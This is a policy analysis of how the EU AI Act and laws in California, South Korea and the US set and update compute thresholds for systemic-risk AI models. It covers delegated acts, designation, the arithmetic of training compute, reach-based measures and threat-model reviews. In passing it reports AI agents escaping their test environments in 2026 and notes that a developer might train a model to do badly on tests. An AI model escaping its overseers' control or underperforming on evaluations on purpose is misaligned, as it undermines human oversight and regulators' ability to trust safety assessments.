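| Exemption for research and testing | Parliament and Council | A new law |

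The list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The Commission can add a use within one of these areas if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this doesn't lower the overall level of protection. If research showed that companion chatbots were seriously harming lonely people, the Commission might well find that the chatbots fitted none of the eight areas. It would then have to propose a law, even if the evidence of harm were strong.

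The two prohibitions that legislators added in 2026 cover AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission could not have added them, because it has no delegated power over the Act's list of prohibited practices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a company may break the rules even if its system has another purpose, when users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators had to decide how much responsibility the maker of an ordinary image generator should bear for its users, and they might want to keep control of the list because such decisions are not merely technical.

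The Commission could use its power to add benchmarks to supplement compute with another proxy, such as a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It probably couldn't replace the compute presumption with one based on the number of users, because Article 51(3) lets it "amend the thresholds", which is a strange way to describe removing one. The power therefore offers only limited help if compute stops tracking capability, and almost none if harm turns out to come from something other than capability.

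### Designating a single model

The Commission can also bring a single model under the systemic-risk rules without changing the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a specialised model that is as good at breaking into computer networks as the largest models. The presumption doesn't apply, but the Commission could designate the model under Article 51(1)(b) as equivalent to the most advanced ones.

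Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation, including the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), the size of the training data, test results and the number of users. One indicator of reach is having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. For the models behind AI agents, the European Commission thinks autonomy and tool use can be decisive. Designation can therefore take account of dangers that the compute threshold misses, including some that come from how widely a model is used.

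A designation comes with different legal protections from a delegated act. Delegated acts are general and can't target an individual company, as EU Monitor's *Procedure for delegated acts* explains. A designation does target one, so the Parliament and the Council get no chance to object. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU courts. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can also request a reassessment after six months, but it needs new and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. A developer would have such a reason if its model were no longer among the most advanced, but would have to go to court if it only thought the Commission had made the wrong decision.

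The Commission can start a designation itself or respond to a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the developer. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) adds that a majority of all the panel's members, currently 31 of 60, must approve it.

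After an alert, the AI Office informs the AI Board and may then investigate. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes, and the Commission can designate the model if the evidence supports it. The panel also has a weaker option, described in the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). If a third of its members support the request, it can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse.

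In July 2025, MLex reported that the Commission was counting on qualified alerts to investigate models during the year before its own enforcement powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel's experts only on 1 June 2026, two months before those powers began, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months.

The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to late November 2026 mention no qualified alert and no designation. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. The panel's October warning that incidents may go unreported was not an alert, because it concerned the industry in general and an alert has to concern a particular model.

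This doesn't yet show that the route has failed. The panel was less than six months old, and the companies' leading models are very likely above the compute threshold already, in which case designating them would change nothing. The AI Office also doesn't have to wait for an alert before it investigates. It sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The route will be properly tested only when a model well below the threshold shows dangerous abilities.

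Designation works best for rare exceptions, because each case requires evidence about a specific model and an evaluation unit of 36 people can't build fifty cases a year. Developers also find designation harder to plan for than a compute threshold, because they can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will find a model equivalent to the most advanced ones. If the Commission had to designate many models of the same size, that would be a good reason to change the threshold instead.

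### Do officials end up making political choices?

Critics of delegation worry that unelected officials will settle political questions under the name of technical updates. In 2022, for example, the Commission used a delegated act to classify some gas and nuclear projects as environmentally sustainable investments, and opponents complained that this was a political decision. An objection in the Parliament needed 353 votes but received 278, with 328 members voting against it. Austria took the Commission to court and lost in 2025.

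The safeguards worked in that the Parliament held a real vote and most of those voting accepted the act. Even so, the safeguards favoured the Commission. The act would have survived even if a few dozen members had changed sides and given its opponents a narrow lead. Members could also only accept or reject the Commission's text, so they couldn't, for instance, keep nuclear power and remove gas.

The objection seems fairly weak for the compute threshold, because the purpose is narrow, the number is public, and both institutions can see which developers a change would affect. It is stronger for the designation criteria, because officials could shift the emphasis from capability to reach, and so cover a different kind of model, while claiming to update a list. Designation itself deserves the closest scrutiny, since no elected body can veto it, but few people would want politicians to vote on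 whether a particular company's model is dangerous.

The safeguards do little about officials who fail to act. The Parliament and the Council can block a new threshold but cannot adopt one without a proposal from the Commission. A deadline can make inaction easier to challenge in court. A 2012 law required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had broken the law. The criteria followed only in 2017. The AI threshold has no such deadline, so someone who sued over it would have to persuade a court that a change had become "necessary", a technical question on which judges usually give the Commission wide discretion.

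Legislators have already set such a deadline for AI. The 2026 amendment gave the Commission a new delegated power to limit duplicate requirements for certain high-risk products, and requires it to adopt the delegated acts by 2 August 2027. Legislators could also have required the Commission to review the compute threshold by a set date and publish a decision, with reasons, on whether to change it.

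### Advice instead of power in California

California's legislators considered giving officials this kind of power but decided against it. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

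SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a Board of Frontier Models that could update the law's scope by regulation. An earlier draft of SB 53 gave a similar power to the state's Attorney General. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's supporters removed that power as one of several changes meant to satisfy opponents. The companies' objection is understandable, since the Attorney General also enforces the law and would have decided which companies it covered. The European Commission has both roles under the AI Act, but the Parliament and the Council can block a new threshold.

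In the final law, the Department of Technology only gives advice. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must recommend whether and how to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It sends its report to the Legislature, which can pass a new law or ignore the advice. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns developers that the thresholds may not keep pace with training techniques.

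The Californian department can, however, recommend much broader changes than the Commission can enact. Bommasani and colleagues had urged legislators to allow for changes to the metrics as well as the numbers, and according to the committee, the department may propose criteria based on a model's capabilities. If compute stopped predicting danger, the department could recommend a different measure in the next yearly report, while the Commission would have to propose an amendment to the Act.

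The law's criteria still favour compute, which makes it harder for the department to recommend a new proxy. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. Compute does well on all three, while test results come too late for the first and may be hard for outsiders to reproduce. The department must also follow a federal definition if one exists and fits the purposes of the law.

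The value of California's yearly reports depends largely on whether anybody responds to them. McCray and colleagues found that a US road safety agency studied its past rules without revising any of them, and California's reports could likewise lead to no changes. Still, an annual report is harder to forget than an unused power, because it gives legislators and journalists a reason to ask about the threshold each year. California could strengthen the system without giving up any legislative control, for example by requiring the legislature to vote on each recommendation within six months.

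South Korea, by contrast, leaves its threshold to a presidential decree. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which the decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. The government can therefore change the figure without a vote in the National Assembly. This is probably the fastest of the three systems to update, but a future government could also raise the threshold so high that no AI system exceeded it.

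### Limits on federal agencies in the United States

If Congress wrote a compute threshold into federal law, it would have to consider how courts treat agencies that revise technical terms. For forty years, judges followed the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*. When a law was ambiguous, they accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge, even if the agency had interpreted the law differently before. An agency could therefore update an old law by giving a vague term a new meaning.

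The Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. They can still find an agency's interpretation persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept it since. An agency that keeps revising its interpretation to follow the technology has neither advantage.

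Suppose Congress required safety tests for "frontier models" without defining the term. An agency might interpret it as models above 10^26 FLOP and, three years later, as models above 10^27. Under *Loper Bright*, anyone who disagreed could ask a court for the best reading of the term, and the court might choose a third meaning that the agency couldn't easily change. The agency would be on much safer legal ground if Congress instructed it to set a compute threshold and revise it regularly. *Loper Bright* accepted that Congress can give agencies this kind of discretion, and judges would then check that the agency had stayed within its powers and explained its decision properly.

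Even an express power may not cover a new proxy. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to power plant emissions in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. If an agency with power over a compute threshold started regulating companies by their number of users instead, it could expect a lawsuit on this ground.

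Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over its power to make laws, but courts allow it to delegate decisions if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The only year in which the Supreme Court struck down laws for lacking such a principle was 1935. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld the EPA's power to set air pollution standards, including those for particles, although Congress had told the agency little more than to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. An instruction to keep a compute threshold in line with the most capable models would be at least as specific. Some justices want a stricter test, but in 2025 the Court again upheld a broad delegation, by six votes to three, in a case about subsidies for telephone and internet services.

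An executive order can also provide for updates, but the next president can cancel it. President Biden's order on AI required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting on large models and to update them regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed reporting rules that kept the threshold at 10^26. President Trump revoked the order four months later, which ended the department's authority under it.

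Congress could copy Article 51(3) of the AI Act without much legal risk, but it couldn't copy the veto in Article 97. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a single chamber of Congress can't cancel an executive decision on its own. To overturn an agency's new threshold, both chambers would have to pass a resolution and then either get the president's signature or override a presidential veto with two-thirds majorities. Since the agency usually works for the same president, Congress would find a new threshold very hard to stop. Members who worry about this may prefer California's approach, or may write limits into the original law, such as a range within which the agency can move the threshold.

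## Recalculating the threshold: the EU's 10^25 FLOP line

The Commission has the power to move the compute threshold. To defend a new number, officials have to decide how to count the computation behind a model and which models the rules should cover, and estimate how soon the number will be out of date. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) worked through these questions in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They are outside experts, and their advice doesn't represent the Commission's position.

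### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. During training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so a simple formula estimates the total:

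C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold. This formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. Meta mostly used passages of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% of the training used passages of 131,000. A detailed count that includes this computation comes to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more. Erben and colleagues consider the short formula good enough in most cases. A developer whose model came out at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would still need the detailed count, because an extra 7%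 would put the model over the threshold.

N covers only the active parameters, and this can change the estimate by far more than 7%. A "mixture of experts" model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If it used all its parameters for every token, the figure would be 1.2 × 10^26.

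Officials can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips reach, and the training time. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second. Chips usually reach 20% to 60% of their peak during training. At 40%, Meta's chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

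Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because a developer can use it without revealing the model's design or the size of its training data. But the method can't separate computation that counts towards the threshold from other work on the same chips. They therefore want developers to report both estimates, and would use the geometric mean to decide whether a model is over the line. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If one method gave 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be about 9.5 × 10^24, so the presumption wouldn't apply.

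Neither method determines which computation counts. Erben and colleagues would include whatever directly changes the final model's parameters. They would exclude abandoned experiments and the generation of most synthetic data (training material produced by another model), because a developer can reuse that data for other models. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that should count. A developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^24 for generating the data would exceed the threshold under the recital, but not under their rule. The Commission could therefore change which models the threshold covers by changing what counts, without changing the 10^25 figure.

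### Reasons to lower the line and reasons to raise it

Better algorithms are the main reason to lower the threshold. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning. Researchers later raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68% by adding about 2% to the computation used in its original training. Small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, so results on one test overstate the change. But to keep the threshold covering models with the same abilities, the Commission would have to lower it as training methods improved.

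A lower threshold would also cover many older models that used the same amount of compute with worse methods. The Commission might then need a second condition, such as a cut-off date to exclude them, which would make the rule harder to apply.

The growth of training runs is the main reason to raise the threshold. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and companies have generally used more efficient algorithms to build more capable models rather than to use less compute. A model that was among the most capable in 2023 may therefore no longer have high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them.

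Erben and colleagues also think that a regulator can thoroughly assess only a limited number of models. This argument has some force, since the Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 people. But the Act lets the AI Office choose which models to evaluate, so it could concentrate on the most advanced ones without changing the threshold. Developers of the other models would still have to spend time and money assessing those models' risks and reporting serious incidents.

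Society's adaptation is also a reason to raise the threshold. A model that finds flaws in software is most dangerous when few defenders have a similar one. Once software companies use such models to repair their own products, the same ability may do much less harm. It's hard to say how quickly society will adapt, but it will probably do so faster in cybersecurity than in biology, because vaccines take longer to distribute than software updates.

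The Act doesn't fully settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51(3) mentions both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms would justify a lower threshold if the aim were to track a fixed level of ability. More efficient hardware would justify a higher one, because it lets more developers reach 10^25 FLOP. But the threshold must also reflect the state of the art, which keeps advancing.

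The disagreement is about whether the threshold should give officials an early look at the newest abilities or let them supervise every model that has a certain dangerous ability. Erben and colleagues choose the first purpose. One could object that a model able to help an amateur make a pathogen doesn't become safe when a better model appears. They respond that regulators should deal with abilities that have spread to cheaper models mainly through other rules, and lower the threshold only as a last resort. That is reasonable when dozens of companies offer the same ability, since strict duties for one of them would achieve little. It is less convincing when only three or four companies have the ability, because a higher threshold could free one of them from those duties while its model is still unusual. The Commission could designate that model individually, but only after somebody had noticed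 it.

### Three ways to keep the number current

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they think 10^25 catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the rules to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Twice a year, officials would review how many models are above the line, how much more capable recent models have become, and how much more efficient training has become. The new number would also match the thresholds in California and South Korea, so a developer could use one calculation for all three jurisdictions.

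They compare three ways of making later changes. The first ties the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run. This avoids meetings and negotiations over a new figure, but the threshold then depends on the decisions of a single company. Among models with a numerical estimate from the research institute Epoch AI, the largest before February 2025 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of one tenth would have been 5 × 10^24, half its present level. When xAI released Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, the threshold would have risen about ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. A developer with a model at 2 × 10^25 would have lost its systemic-risk duties because a competitor had trained a larger model.

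Companies could also exploit this rule. A leading developer might publicise a very large run to lift the line above its own smaller models, or keep quiet about one to keep the line low and its rivals covered. The rule does not account for better algorithms, which can make a model dangerous at a small fraction of the largest run's compute. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall growth trend instead of one record run, which would remove the sudden jumps but not the other problems.

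The second way is to review the threshold at fixed intervals, with officials consulting companies and technical experts. Developers know when a change may come, and officials have time to look at evidence about risk as well as compute. With reviews every six months, the threshold would have to allow for the compute used in the largest training runs to roughly double before the next review. Companies might time their training or disclosures around the review dates. A breakthrough just after a review could go unaddressed for half a year, unless the rules allowed emergency changes.

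Twice-yearly reviews also fit badly with the procedure for delegated acts, which can take longer than six months. Officials could be starting the next review before the result of the last one had taken effect. The Commission could perhaps adopt several steps in a single act, such as 10^26 FLOP immediately and 2 × 10^26 six months later. The Parliament and the Council might find that harder to accept, because they would be approving thresholds whose effects nobody could yet see.

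In the third approach, a permanent expert body continuously monitors the technology and proposes changes when they seem necessary. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this approach, although they also want the twice-yearly reviews. Permanent staff can react quickly and build up knowledge that an occasional committee lacks. But the body needs enough good specialists, and developers can't predict when it will act. Training a large model usually takes two to six months, so a company could start a run under one threshold and finish it under another.

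All three approaches share a weakness, because the companies with the most to gain or lose hold most of the relevant information. An expert body can at least ask questions about a suspicious figure. Erben and colleagues suggest making the body's decisions more predictable by publishing a non-binding range for future thresholds, based on the growth of training compute.

### How long a tenfold rise would last

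The useful life of a new threshold depends on how fast the largest training runs grow. If they grow by a factor g each year, they become ten times larger in log 10 / log g years. That is about 20 months at fourfold growth and about 17 months at fivefold growth.

Legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023, three years ago. Over three years, growth at these rates multiplies the largest runs by 4^3 = 64 to 5^3 = 125. The table shows where the threshold would be if it had kept its original position relative to them:

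| Date | At fourfold growth | At fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| December 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| December 2025 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| December 2026 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| December 2027 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^27 |

On this calculation, a tenfold rise would have offset the growth only until sometime between May and August 2025. The Joint Research Centre published the study on 10 October 2025, so the proposed 10^26 was already slightly behind. If the Commission adopted it now, the threshold would still be 6 to 12 times lower, relative to the largest runs, than it was when legislators chose it. A single correction will therefore go out of date, though this doesn't make 10^26 a bad choice, since nobody has shown that the original position was the right one.

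The growth rate itself may have changed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four- to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The rate that Erben and colleagues used therefore still describes the long-run trend, and may even be a little low, but a six-year average may not show a slowdown in the last year.

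Estimates for individual models offer some evidence of a slowdown. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's research summary is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok-3's. If the record had grown four- to fivefold a year from Grok-3 onwards, it would have reached roughly 5 to 8 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Grok-3 was unusually large for its time, so starting from it probably exaggerates the slowdown. Many developers also don't publish their compute, so a much larger run could easily have taken place without outsiders being able to estimate it.

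The leading developers have been adding hardware, and Epoch AI expected their computing capacity to grow about fourfold in 2026, based on their plans and outside forecasts. They use part of this capacity to serve customers and run experiments, so their largest training runs may not have grown as fast. Four- to fivefold growth in these runs is a sensible assumption for 2026, but not a measured figure.

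Growth in training compute could also slow after 2027 because training runs may stop getting longer. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI thinks those longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Leading developers should reach that limit around 2027, or possibly as late as 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and a tenfold rise in the threshold would last about 22 months instead of 17. Developers could also make up the difference by using more chips. In either case, the Commission would need to change the threshold again within about two years.

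### How many models are above the line

Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across the three dates, their intervals run from 25 to 2,007 models. The Commission's evaluation unit would have more staff than models at the low end and 56 models per staff member at the high end, so the range is too wide to guide hiring. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a narrower estimate of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

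By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that were probably below the line but might be above it. It counts a model and its later adaptations as one entry, including the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B. The list includes three video generators and a Llama model that was still in training. It covers models worldwide, whether or not they are offered in the EU, so the number covered by the Act's duties may well be smaller.

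The count is also less certain than it looks. When developers don't disclose enough, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's test results. It checked this method on models whose compute was known and found that its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B above the line, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although the true figure was below it, at 7.9 × 10^24. For eight of the 33 models, Epoch AI gives no figure and infers from their abilities and their developers' resources that they are above the line.

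The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 developers, which fits the assumption by the drafters of the Code of Practice that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk models. OpenAI has eight of the models, Google six and Anthropic five. The number of companies is the better guide to the total burden if one team at a company can prepare much of the risk assessment for all its models, but the number of models matters more for evaluators who have to test each one.

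Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have removed most of the models from the list. Of the 25 models with estimates, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above that level, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. A few of the eight models without estimates may also have been above it. The proposed threshold would therefore probably have covered fewer models in mid-2025 than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted.

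The proposed threshold would have met its own target for about eight months before covering too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If the number grew steadily during 2026, it passed 20 in about August.

This projection is also uncertain, with a range of 10 to 80 models for the start of 2027 and 61 to 528 for 2030. It covers only notable models, such as those that set a record on a recognised test, so it may miss less prominent ones. It also counts every model ever released. If developers withdraw old models as they release new ones, fewer will need supervision at any one time, and the threshold will remain workable for longer. The Commission could get a much better count from developers, who must notify it of every model that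 meets the condition.

### The update that never came

By the summer of 2025, many people involved thought the threshold was out of date. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for MLex on 30 July that the Commission would brief member states on its plans at the AI Board meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent voice on its dangers, supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The mechanism would presumably have given developers a clearer way to contest the presumption, which the Act already lets them do.

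The French developer Mistral is the only EU company on Epoch AI's list, with two models at about 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would have freed both from the presumption, so France had a clear interest in an increase. The Commission couldn't lawfully raise the threshold to help Mistral, but raising it to reflect the state of the art would have had the same effect. This probably makes any increase harder to defend in public, even when the technical case is good.

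The Commission kept the threshold separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre published the proposal for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A month later, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026 and left the threshold unchanged. No delegated act followed either. According to MLex, the Commission's priorities for applying the AI Act in 2026 focused on procedural rules for general-purpose models, test environments for companies and the AI Office's role in supervising the market.

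In April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had asked it to. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. The threshold was unchanged when the Commission's power to enforce the rules began in August. On 23 November 2026, the Commission's official text of Article 51 still gave 10^25 FLOP.

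The Commission may have had good reasons to wait. It had little experience with the rules, and developers could plan around a stable number. Releasing several companies from safety duties would also have looked odd after AI agents escaped from their test environments in 2026. But the Commission hasn't published a decision to keep 10^25, so outsiders can't tell whether it examined the evidence and rejected a change or never reached a conclusion.

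The delay has probably done more to waste effort than to create danger, because the old threshold still catches the largest models, along with many that are no longer among the largest. A threshold that is too high would do more harm if it exempted a dangerous model that nobody then designated. This is a good reason to be cautious about a large increase, but it gets weaker as more models cross the threshold. With 200 models above it, the AI Office would have to choose which to examine, and companies would no longer learn much from the presumption about whether officials considered their models dangerous.

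### Measures other than compute

Some of these problems come from the particular number, and others would affect any fixed limit on the resources used to build a model. A limit on training cost, for instance, would age nearly as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models is rising 3.5-fold a year, so costs would catch up with a tenfold increase in the limit in about 22 months. Officials would also have to account for exchange rates, discounts and companies that own their chips.

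Test results are closer to what the law is meant to measure, but they come only after training, and a developer might train its model to do badly on a test. Any threshold score would need regular revision as well, because the best models soon reach the top of most tests. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, therefore consider compute much more suitable as a first filter than the other measures people have proposed, while calling it an imperfect proxy for risk. (Lennart Heim also worked on the study that recommended 10^26, so the two works aren't independent support for compute.)

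Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define a model's reach as the number of people who interact directly with it. They are concerned with risks that come from wide use even when a model isn't especially capable. Suppose 50 million Europeans ask the same modest chatbot for career advice, and it steers women slightly more often towards lower-paid jobs. Each answer does little harm, but together the answers could affect a whole labour market. If the chatbot took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, it would fall below the compute threshold.

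Fernandez Llorca and colleagues would count people who use a model through its own website or app, and people who reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build the model into their products. Developers would have to report these figures only above a certain size, and officials would then set the level of reach that triggers further scrutiny. They propose this measure as a supplement to compute and capability tests.

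Reach is hard to measure. A developer knows how many requests arrive through its API, but may not know whether a million of them come from a million people or from one company. If anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers, the developer may have no usage figures. The definition also leaves out people who are affected by a model but don't use it. If a bank had a model screen thousands of loan applications a day, only a few bank employees would count as users.

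If the threshold were based on a model's reach instead of its compute, officials wouldn't have to raise it a hundredfold every three years. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so the number of EU users can't keep growing fivefold a year, although more models would cross the threshold as more people took up AI. The main disadvantage of a reach threshold is that it works only after release. The internal research model in OpenAI's July incident had no public users, so a rule based on reach wouldn't have covered it until it had already escaped onto other people's computers.

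Compute and reach therefore work better together, because compute can identify the largest models before release and reach can later identify smaller ones that millions of people have come to rely on. A law that added a presumption based on reach would also need different duties, because officials would learn little about a chatbot's career advice from a test for dangerous abilities.

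## Mandatory reviews of threat models

Officials can keep a threshold up to date and still be wrong about how harm happens. Mandatory reviews require someone to re-examine the threat models behind the law, which are the stated paths from an actor or system, through a capability, to a specific harm.

### The parts of a threat model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangers the company tests its models for, contains a typical threat model. A novice with basic technical training wants to make a known biological weapon. An AI model helps far more than the tools of 2021 could have, for instance by explaining why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. The novice gets through five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and many people die.

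| Part | In this example | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A novice with basic training | Who else could do this now, including a model acting alone? |
| Capability | Expert help with laboratory work | Which models have this ability, and do the tests still measure it? |
| Path | Five stages, from idea to release | Which stage still stops most people, and is there a new way around it? |
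| Harm | Deaths from an attack | How bad would an attack be with today's defences? |

The harm happens only if all four parts of the threat model hold, so a reviewer who checks only what models can do misses the other three. For example, models might give excellent advice, but hardly anyone might be able to grow the biological agent without a proper laboratory. In that case, controls on laboratory suppliers could prevent more deaths than another safety test.

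The correction officials need depends on which part of the threat model is out of date. If the capability has spread to small models, a compute threshold will not cover those models. If defences have improved, some duties may no longer be worth their cost. If the actor has changed from a person to the model itself, as when AI agents left their test environments in 2026, duties that begin at release come too late.

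A reviewer can also check only whether a company did what it promised, without examining any of the four parts. This compliance check would catch a company that skipped its biology tests, but it wouldn't reveal that the company should have been testing for something else.

### Who has to review what

The AI Act, the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 all require regular reviews, but they differ in how far the reviewer must question the list of risks:

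| Reviewer | Subject | How often | Must the reviewer question the list of risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Prohibited practices and high-risk uses | Every year | Yes, but not the eight areas that contain the high-risk uses |
| Commission | The eight areas, transparency duties and supervision | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Yes, for the areas |
| Commission | The whole AI Act | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | It may, but the Act doesn't specifically say so |
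| Signatories of the Code | Their safety frameworks | At least every 12 months | Partly |
| Signatories of the Code | Reports on their most capable models | Usually every six months | Yes, but they can't remove four fixed risks |
| Large developers under SB 53 | Their safety frameworks | At least every year | No |

*Article 112* of the EU AI Act sets out the Commission's review duties. The yearly review covers lists of uses and practices, not the theory behind the compute threshold. The Commission doesn't have to evaluate the Act as a whole until August 2029, five years after it entered into force. If the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year over those five years, they would be roughly 1,000 to 3,000 times larger by the end. The Commission can review the theory earlier, but the schedule doesn't require it to.

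Companies that sign the Code have a much tighter schedule. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk, requires a company to assess its safety framework within 12 months of putting a model on the market and every 12 months after that. The company must do so sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. In each assessment, it checks whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework suits the risks of its models, taking into account how it expects to develop and sell them over the next 12 months.

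The reports on individual models come closer to a review of threat models. A company must normally update the report on each of its most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is no riskier than a model already assessed. For each update, the company repeats its risk assessment. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, describes scenarios in which they could occur, and works out the paths to harm. The Code calls this last step "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity.

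The company must include four risks, whatever it finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It can add others. Requiring these four is a sensible precaution, because a shorter list would save companies money. But if one of them turned out to be minor, companies would have to keep assessing it until someone revised the Code. The experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to set up regular revisions, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

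SB 53 leaves developers the least room to decide which risks to review. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year, but the law itself defines that risk. The definition covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and that happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A developer could therefore meet the review requirement without considering risks to elections. The yearly advice from California's Department of Technology doesn't have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

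### The Commission's first yearly review

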